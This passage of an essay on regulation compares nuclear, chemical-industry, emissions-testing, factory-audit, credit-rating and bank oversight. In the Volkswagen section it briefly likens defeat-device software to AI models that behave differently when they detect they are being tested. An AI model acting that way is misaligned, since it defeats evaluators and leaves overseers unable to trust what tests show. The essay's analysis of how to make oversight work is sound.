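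Secrecy probably makes the inspections more candid, since an engineer will admit more to a colleague from another plant if no lawyer or journalist will read what they say. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether low grades predict trouble, or whether INPO is lenient with powerful members. The public has to trust INPO's account of itself, and even official descriptions of INPO aren't fully independent. The NRC and INPO jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), in which the United States reported to other countries on the safety of its reactors.

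### A code without inspectors

The chemical industry had a public-relations problem as well as a safety problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, members of its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified a code called Responsible Care, which every company had to adopt to remain a member.

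Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

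Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for that reason. Competition law limited its power to punish members.

Such a scheme can attract heavy polluters, because they gain more from the badge than clean companies do and outsiders can't tell which members deserve it. After joining, a polluter may also make less effort to improve, because the badge has reduced the pressure to do so. A company can even use the badge to defend itself after an accident, by claiming that it followed accepted practice.

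### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database. From 1987 to 1996, they followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These firms were larger than average and owned about a third of the plants.

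They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated each plant's relative emissions as E − E\*, where E is its weighted emissions and E\* is the amount expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. A positive number means the plant was dirtier than expected. They standardized these scores and averaged them for each firm.

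Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, that adjustment relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not sped up improvement, but were less confident that it had slowed improvement.

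The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Someone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might have credited the code.

The members may also have compared poorly with other firms because they reported their emissions more honestly. Membership was voluntary too, and firms that expected trouble cutting pollution may have been more eager to join.

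In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of which firms chose to join. They used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. If many such plants become cleaner, the programme probably helped.

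The version of the study published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect equalled about four years' progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants had found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis, which suggests that the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

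The method would produce a wrong result if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, but this error should have made the programme look better than it was. Neither analysis supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a more encouraging result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital.

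Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To allow for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked at the share of a firm's pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants that it had to reduce by law anyway. A larger share made joining cheaper but, they argue, had no direct effect on accidents, because filtering emissions doesn't prevent explosions. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a fall of 69.3%.

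A simpler method, which compared members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Given the members' actual accident rate, that would be a fall of about 30%.

The larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. In slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 accidents of the types most closely related to the code. The second figure covers only some of the accidents in the first, so it can't be larger, and at least one of the estimates must be well off. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but probably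 fewer than two in three.

Their explanation for the contrast between accidents and pollution is persuasive. An explosion destroys the company's own property, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the annual report and discuss safety with their peers. Cutting pollution, however, usually requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The code seems to have worked best where companies already had a financial reason to follow it, much as Hausman found with nuclear outages.

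Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after Bhopal, but less once the programme existed. Investors may have correctly judged that members had become safer. They may also have responded to good publicity, since a trade association can protect its industry's reputation without making its members safer.

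### Outside certification

Critics had long asked for independent checks. In 2002 a representative of the programme told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the association had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed certification by an outside party.

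*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the change in accident frequency and severity after 2005 did not differ significantly between member plants and other plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants.

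Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. This concern applies less to the emissions result, because plants report emissions every year. One likely explanation is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have good procedures for monitoring pollution without reducing it. Members also hired and paid their certifiers.

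The association gave up another source of outside criticism. It abolished its panel of public advisers in 2000 and the panel's replacement in 2006, according to a former panel member writing in The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*.

### What separates the two schemes

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared fate | A serious accident at one reactor could threaten them all | Bhopal hurt the whole industry, but companies sold many products in many markets |
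| Penalties | Higher insurance rates, shame before other chief executives, a report to the NRC | Expulsion on paper, mild pressure from peers |
| Inspection | Teams of nuclear specialists visit every station | Companies assessed themselves |
| State agency | The NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforced their own rules, not the code |
| Link to lobbying | A separate organisation lobbies for the industry | The same association ran the code and lobbied |

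Comparing two schemes that differ in five ways can't show which difference matters most, but the evidence suggests that some of these conditions are not enough on their own. Bhopal gave chemical companies a shared interest in safety, but many still did little about pollution. Certification brought in outsiders but had no clear effect. At Peach Bottom, expert inspectors found the problems and chief executives applied pressure, but the plant kept running badly until the NRC closed it.

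King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who understand the plant but don't belong to the trade association. Few industries have them, since most people with the right knowledge work for the companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly solves this by employing its own specialists, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes the penalties.

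The oil industry could have copied this arrangement after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The presidential commission on the spill considered an industry body whose evaluations might go to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, instead created its own safety centre. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* later called for a body with no advocacy role, and suggested making the centre independent and membership compulsory.

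The NRC itself has come under political pressure since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Supporters of faster licensing argue that excessive caution has held back a clean source of power.

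These measures mainly concern the approval of new reactors, so their effect on existing plants is likely to be indirect. But an operator with a poor INPO grade has less reason to worry if it believes the NRC won't shut it down. A commissioner who fears dismissal may also hesitate to order an expensive shutdown. The NRC hesitated at Davis-Besse even though its commissioners had more protection then.

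## Tests and audits paid for by the firm: Volkswagen and the factories of Gujarat

Many regulators rely on tests and audits that the firm pays for. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme hired and paid their outside certifiers, and certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Such checks can fail because the firm has learned to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, or because the tester reports what the client wants, as factory auditors did in the Indian state of Gujarat. Changing who pays the tester can make reports more honest, but an honest tester will still pass a car that runs clean only in the laboratory.

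### Software that detected the test

Regulators have traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds for a set time. Because every car follows the same schedule, officials can compare the results fairly and any laboratory can repeat the test. Manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like, because the schedule is published.

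From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when this test was under way. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lists the software's inputs as steering-wheel position, vehicle speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers can run at 50 miles an hour with nobody turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens for long on a road.

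During a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law calls such software a "defeat device" and bans it. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers whose road tests exposed the cars, writes that a manufacturer must balance emissions against running costs, engine costs and warranty claims, among other factors. Relaxing the controls on the road let Volkswagen avoid part of that trade-off.

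Like Chubu's earthquake calculations, Volkswagen's laboratory results were genuine. The car would have passed every time, even if government engineers had repeated the test in their own laboratory, as long as they followed the published schedule. AI models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested pose a similar problem.

### A road test for $69,387

The tests that exposed Volkswagen came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed on American roads. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), a team at West Virginia University heard about the project in November 2012 from representatives of Horiba, a maker of emission-measuring equipment. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

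ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes the tests the money paid for. The team fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California covering a range of driving conditions. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator.

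Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so neither the routes nor diesel engines in general could easily explain the Volkswagen readings.

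*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) showed a large gap between laboratory and road emissions but could not show what caused it. A faulty part could also have produced high readings. Volkswagen told the regulators that it had technical problems, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix them. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The state and the EPA then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device.

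The threat to withhold approval gave Volkswagen a reason to answer, just as it gives drug companies a reason to answer the FDA's questions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the university's work with raising the questions that led the two agencies to the software. Luck also helped, and "Serendipity played a major role", according to Thiruvengadam's slides. The university might have found nothing if it had tested a different set of three cars.

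The EPA announced its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* shows that the claims were still allegations at that stage. They covered about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015), and later about 590,000. Volkswagen admitted installing such software in 11 million diesel engines worldwide, according to *EU parliament urges new checks to stop emissions cheating* (2017).

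In June and December 2016, Volkswagen entered two multi-billion-dollar settlements with the EPA, according to European Sources Online. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to American criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars. If Volkswagen had put its chance of getting caught at 10%, the expected penalty would have been about $730 a car. A manufacturer might compare that with the cost of better emission controls. These figures exclude buying back cars and compensating owners, which cost Volkswagen more than the penalties.

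The harm was larger in Europe, where diesel cars were much more common. A study in Nature, summarised by ICCT (2017), estimated that excess nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles of every make caused 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015. Heavy vehicles had ten times the impact of diesel cars there, so the cars accounted for roughly 100 of those deaths. In the European Union, cars and other light vehicles accounted for six in ten such deaths.

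### What European authorities knew

European officials had more evidence than the Americans. ICCT (2014) published road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars on 97 trips, covering 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data were taking part in the European Commission's working group on road tests, so the people advising the Commission had much of this evidence a year before the scandal.

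The European Parliament set up an inquiry in December 2015, and its findings appear in Gieseke and Gerbrandy's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). The Parliament's summary, *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), describes large discrepancies between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The Commission and member states had known about them for more than a decade, according to L24's *Car emissions*. Yet no national authority suspected or looked for defeat devices, and all of them ran only the standard approval tests.

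The way Europe approved cars explains part of this. A manufacturer could apply to the authority of any member state, and approval in one country let it sell the car in all of them. The manufacturer also chose a testing service from those the authority recognised, and paid it directly. Even if 27 of the 28 authorities had been strict, a manufacturer could have applied to the remaining one. A strict authority would have lost fees, and its testing services would have lost work, without keeping dirty cars off its own country's roads.

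This system gave officials little reason to question carmakers closely, but it didn't cause Volkswagen's cheating. The company cheated in the same way in the United States, where it could not choose a more lenient country to approve its cars.

Officials also had respectable reasons to do nothing. European law judged a car by its laboratory result, so a car that polluted more on the road was not breaking the limit. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration raise emissions, so an official who saw a high road reading could blame an unrealistic test. The Commission blamed the test and began working on a better one.

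That explanation becomes less plausible as the gap widens, and checking it would have taken little effort. An authority could have run the usual laboratory schedule on a warm engine, or for a few minutes longer, and watched for a sudden jump in emissions.

The law banning defeat devices was also unclear about exceptions. It allowed manufacturers to reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine, and many companies relied on this exception to reduce them in cool weather. According to Parltrack, which follows the Parliament's proceedings, the inquiry concluded that most diesel vehicles seemed to use some defeat strategy. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exception in December 2020 by ruling that preventing wear and clogging did not justify a defeat device.

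After the scandal broke, member states hesitated to act, although the Commission expected them to investigate. Parltrack's record of the inquiry states that they had ordered no compulsory recalls and withdrawn no approvals, and that this inaction contravened EU law. These conclusions come from a parliamentary committee and are not court rulings.

The Volkswagen case is stronger evidence of neglect than of capture. The limits on nitrogen oxides defined the public interest clearly enough, and the authorities plainly let manufacturers act against it. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the industry caused the neglect, and competition between countries for approval work could have caused much of it without any pressure from manufacturers.

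### Road tests and market checks

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable equipment like the kit from West Virginia. On the road, a car could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. The allowance was partly for measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

The European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* called for road tests under a wide range of temperatures, speeds, altitudes and engine loads. Varying the conditions this much makes it harder for software to detect a test. But the tests still need limits to keep results fair, and a manufacturer can design a car to do well within those limits and badly outside them.

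A second reform, in effect since September 2020, covers cars already on sale. Member states must test a minimum number of them each year. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 a car. A company can't easily prepare a special car for these tests, as it can for an approval test, because officials pick the cars from dealers or private owners.

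Diesel cars approved under the road test generally emit much less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than earlier models. It is harder to say how much of that improvement came from the market checks, because the road test, better technology and the scandal all arrived within a few years.

### Auditors and their clients in Gujarat

Volkswagen's testers could be entirely honest and still miss the fraud. In Gujarat, the auditors themselves supplied the false numbers.

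The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with official inspections, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the board.

The scheme's formal rules included serious safeguards. Each four-person team needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

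Few people trusted the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board barely read the audits, and industry went to court to overturn the audit requirement, arguing that the board wasn't following up on them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. At random, they put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules worked like this:

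1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

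The researchers scored accuracy by calculating (a − b)/s for each pollutant, where a is the auditor's reading, b is the backcheck reading and s is the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. For sulphur dioxide, s was 108 parts per million and the legal limit was 40. An auditor who reported 36 where the backcheck found 90 would score −54/108, or −0.5. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

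### Honest reports and cleaner water

The researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

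| Measure | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Readings can cluster just under a limit without fraud. Plants might spend just enough on cleaning equipment to pass, or a captured regulator might have set the limit near what most plants already emitted. The backchecks ruled out both explanations, because the true readings varied widely and many exceeded the limit.

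The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had merely attracted more honest auditors.

The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

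The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% at plants under the old rules and less than three percentage points higher at plants under the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them presumably remained over the limit.

The board's enforcement pattern explains why. It responded with a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. A truthful audit therefore posed little risk to a moderate polluter but could lead to the closure of an extreme one. If the board had punished nobody, honest audits would probably have changed nothing except the auditors' records.

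The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 a plant and benefits of $7,300. They couldn't say how much each measure contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. But reported pollution at those plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, so the bonus probably helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time, plants or auditors might have found a way to bribe the backcheckers.

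### Why extra inspections achieved little

If the board's problem was poor information, more inspections by its own staff might be a simpler remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this too, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. From 960 polluting plants, they randomly chose 481 and raised inspections there to the official minimum. Each of those plants had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. That averages about three extra visits a year, and inspections more than doubled.

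Compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random, whereas the board's inspectors had been choosing their own targets. When they chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the only ones the board usually punished severely.

Suppose that 5 plants in 100 are extreme polluters. Out of a hundred random visits, about five will be to one of these plants. If inspectors know roughly where to look and visit each of the five ten times, the same staff will make 50 such visits. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the board chose which plants to visit as when the same number of visits were random.

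Fixed rules and random selection are a common remedy for capture because they take away the discretion that lets an official favour a friend. In Gujarat they would also have kept inspectors from using what they knew about the plants. The researchers still judged the board's information poor and thought better monitoring would reduce emissions. It might be sensible to let inspectors choose most of their visits and assign the rest at random, to check whether they had been avoiding any plants.

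### When borrowers began to pay for bond ratings

Bond ratings offer similar evidence. A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower won't repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

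Jiang and colleagues calculated that the average increase, about a fifth of a rating category, saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. This increase was much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good grade. If S&P had been too harsh before and the new ratings were right, the greater accuracy would not have favoured those bonds in particular.

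A long relationship between a company and its rating agency may have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, since they paid less for those companies' bonds.

Going back to charging investors for ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so they want high ratings on bonds that pay high interest. The working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli 2020) found that an agency paid by investors tended to upgrade high-interest bonds. Whoever pays may have an interest in the result, which is an argument for a pool like Gujarat's, where no single client pays the auditor's fee.

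The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends letting issuers pay for their ratings, pointing out that even during the financial crisis of 2008–2009, better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than worse-rated ones. Both sides can be right, because if an agency moves every bond up one grade, the ranking stays correct, but anyone who relies on the grade itself takes on more risk than they think. A safety regulator usually needs to know the absolute level of risk, because it has to decide whether a plant is safe enough to run, and a ranking of plants doesn't settle that.

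### Risks without an agreed measure

Duflo and colleagues believe auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where the client hires them, but they warn that their results may not hold in other industries. Their remedy depended on a cheap second measurement. A backchecker could visit the same outlet within a couple of weeks, test for the same pollutant with the same method and compare the two readings.

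Many dangerous technologies allow no such check on an auditor's accuracy. If one auditor puts the yearly chance of a disastrous flood at a nuclear plant at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, a decade without a flood is almost no evidence of who was right. A bonus for accuracy would therefore be paid generations late, if at all.

A regulator could instead reward auditors for agreeing with a second expert, but experts often share training and methods, so two who agree can both be wrong. The Japanese civil engineers' method for estimating tsunamis was widely accepted in the profession, and by its estimates Fukushima Daiichi did not need a defence against a 15-metre wave.

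Other parts of the Gujarat package can be used even when nobody can check whether an audit is accurate. A public body can assign the auditor and pay a fixed fee for a software audit as well as a pollution audit, and an auditor whose fee is certain has less reason to please the client. The protection would be weaker without backchecks, though. Duflo and colleagues warn that plants could then easily undo the effect of higher fees with payments on the side.

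Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Few outside firms can examine flight-control software or an advanced AI model, and the developer often pays those that can. A regulator with only three qualified auditors may hesitate to disqualify one. An auditor can take months to learn a complex system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, though Mählmann's results show the danger of letting assignments run too long.

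A regulator could partly substitute for backchecks by planting a known fault in a test system or a set of safety documents and scoring the auditors on whether they find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planting faults would catch an auditor who never looked, but it would show much less about whether a diligent one could find a fault that nobody had thought to plant. The single-sensor design of MCAS, for example, was a fault that most of the people who approved it had not thought of.

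## Examiners stationed inside large banks

Gujarat's auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, whereas some American bank examiners work full-time inside one of the country's largest banks. Banks are therefore a good place to study what overseers do when they have plenty of access. The AI developer Anthropic has compared its own embedded evaluators with bank examiners. Constant access narrows the information gap, but it can also lead examiners to think like the bankers around them. Even examiners who find serious faults can be slow to make a bank fix them.

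### What examiners see and what they can demand

A resident examiner is employed by a public agency but works at the bank. The Federal Reserve, one of several US federal bank regulators, calls the daily work "continuous monitoring". Examiners meet managers, read the bank's internal risk reports and compare notes with other supervisors, often every week or month. If a trading desk exceeds its risk limit on Monday, a resident examiner can ask about it on Tuesday, while an examiner who visits once a year might arrive long after the desk is back within its limit.

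Examiners also grade the bank in six areas, from 1 (best) to 5, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The areas include capital, management and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). Examiners then give an overall grade, which is not a simple average of the six scores. The Federal Reserve separately grades the parent companies of large banks on capital, liquidity and governance.

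When examiners find a fault, they can increase the pressure in roughly this order:

1. They mention the fault to managers or describe it in a written advisory.
2. They issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix.
3. If the fault is more urgent, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention".
4. They lower the bank's grade, which can restrict its expansion.
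5. They ask the bank's directors to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to make specified repairs.
6. The agency issues a formal order, fines the bank or removes its managers.

The grades and most of the earlier steps are confidential, partly because news of a bad grade could start a run on the bank. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether examiners act on what they find, as it does with INPO's inspections of nuclear plants.

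Cultural capture could develop among resident examiners because they depend on the bank's employees for documents, explanations and quick answers. Those employees may become less helpful if an examiner presses a criticism hard. After a few years, she may also know them better than she knows her colleagues at the agency.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of Wall Street's largest firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, commissioned a confidential study of the New York Fed's culture from David Beim, a Columbia University professor. Beim found that examiners stationed inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought it best to avoid confrontation. He described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop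 Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reported that examiners were also afraid to speak up.

The New York Fed had little reason to commission an unfair attack on itself, so the study is fairly strong evidence that its examiners were too deferential. It can't show how many decisions would have been different with bolder examiners.

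Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, two years after Beim's study. She worked as an examiner inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs from that November until May 2012, reviewed how the firm handled conflicts of interest, and concluded that it had no adequate policy on them. Her superiors disagreed, and she secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. In one, her boss asked, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Segarra offered to go through her evidence with more senior officials and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*.

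The New York Fed dismissed her, and she said it was retaliation for refusing to change her finding. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reported the New York Fed's reply that the decision was "based entirely on performance grounds". A judge threw out her lawsuit because federal law did not protect her claim, according to ProPublica's *Fed Tapes*. The ruling did not settle why the New York Fed dismissed her.

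Dudley told a Senate hearing that senior supervisors thought Goldman did have a policy, and that the argument had been over whether it did. Goldman said it had taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest for a long time. ThinkAdvisor's *'Regulatory Capture' by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014) reports that the firm announced a new policy on the day the recordings became public. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that Goldman had lacked a policy, since a firm can also tighten an existing one under bad publicity.

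Beim testified that the recordings vividly illustrated the problems he had found in 2009. *Senate Hearing 113-570* also refers to troubling reports from former employees about the team examining JPMorgan. These accounts come from people in dispute with their employer, so they can't show how common such pressure was. Segarra's superiors were entitled to overrule her, since an examiner with a few months at a bank can be wrong. Asking her to change her own conclusion is more worrying, because the agency's file would then contain no record of the disagreement.

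### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 as those customers deposited large sums, mostly above the limit for government insurance. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if interest rates rise to 4%. The bank could avoid that loss by holding the bond for ten years, but only if its depositors didn't withdraw their money sooner.

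Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of SVB's failure reports that the bank had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. SVB had a dedicated team of supervisors, though they may not have been stationed at the bank. They had known about many of its weaknesses for more than a year.

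| When | What examiners found | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–2022 | Weak control of interest-rate risk, in three successive examinations | Advisories only, until a formal finding in November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Six faults in how SVB managed liquidity | The liquidity grade stayed satisfactory |
| Late 2021 | Signs that governance was deficient | Officials postponed a downgrade, partly because the previous team had just graded SVB satisfactory |
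| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | The first downgrade since at least 2017, in August 2022 |
| August 2022 | Governance graded "Deficient-1" | Staff worked on a memorandum of understanding but hadn't delivered it when SVB failed |

SVB also changed its own measurements. In April 2022 its interest-rate model showed a breach of the bank's risk limit, and managers changed the model's deposit assumptions instead of reducing the risk. When SVB failed its internal liquidity tests, managers raised some extra funding but also switched to less demanding assumptions. Unlike the NRA at Hamaoka, the Federal Reserve had plenty of other evidence of problems. In December 2022 the supervisory team warned senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. In February 2023 a briefing for the Federal Reserve's governing Board named SVB as an example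 of a large bank with significant risks.

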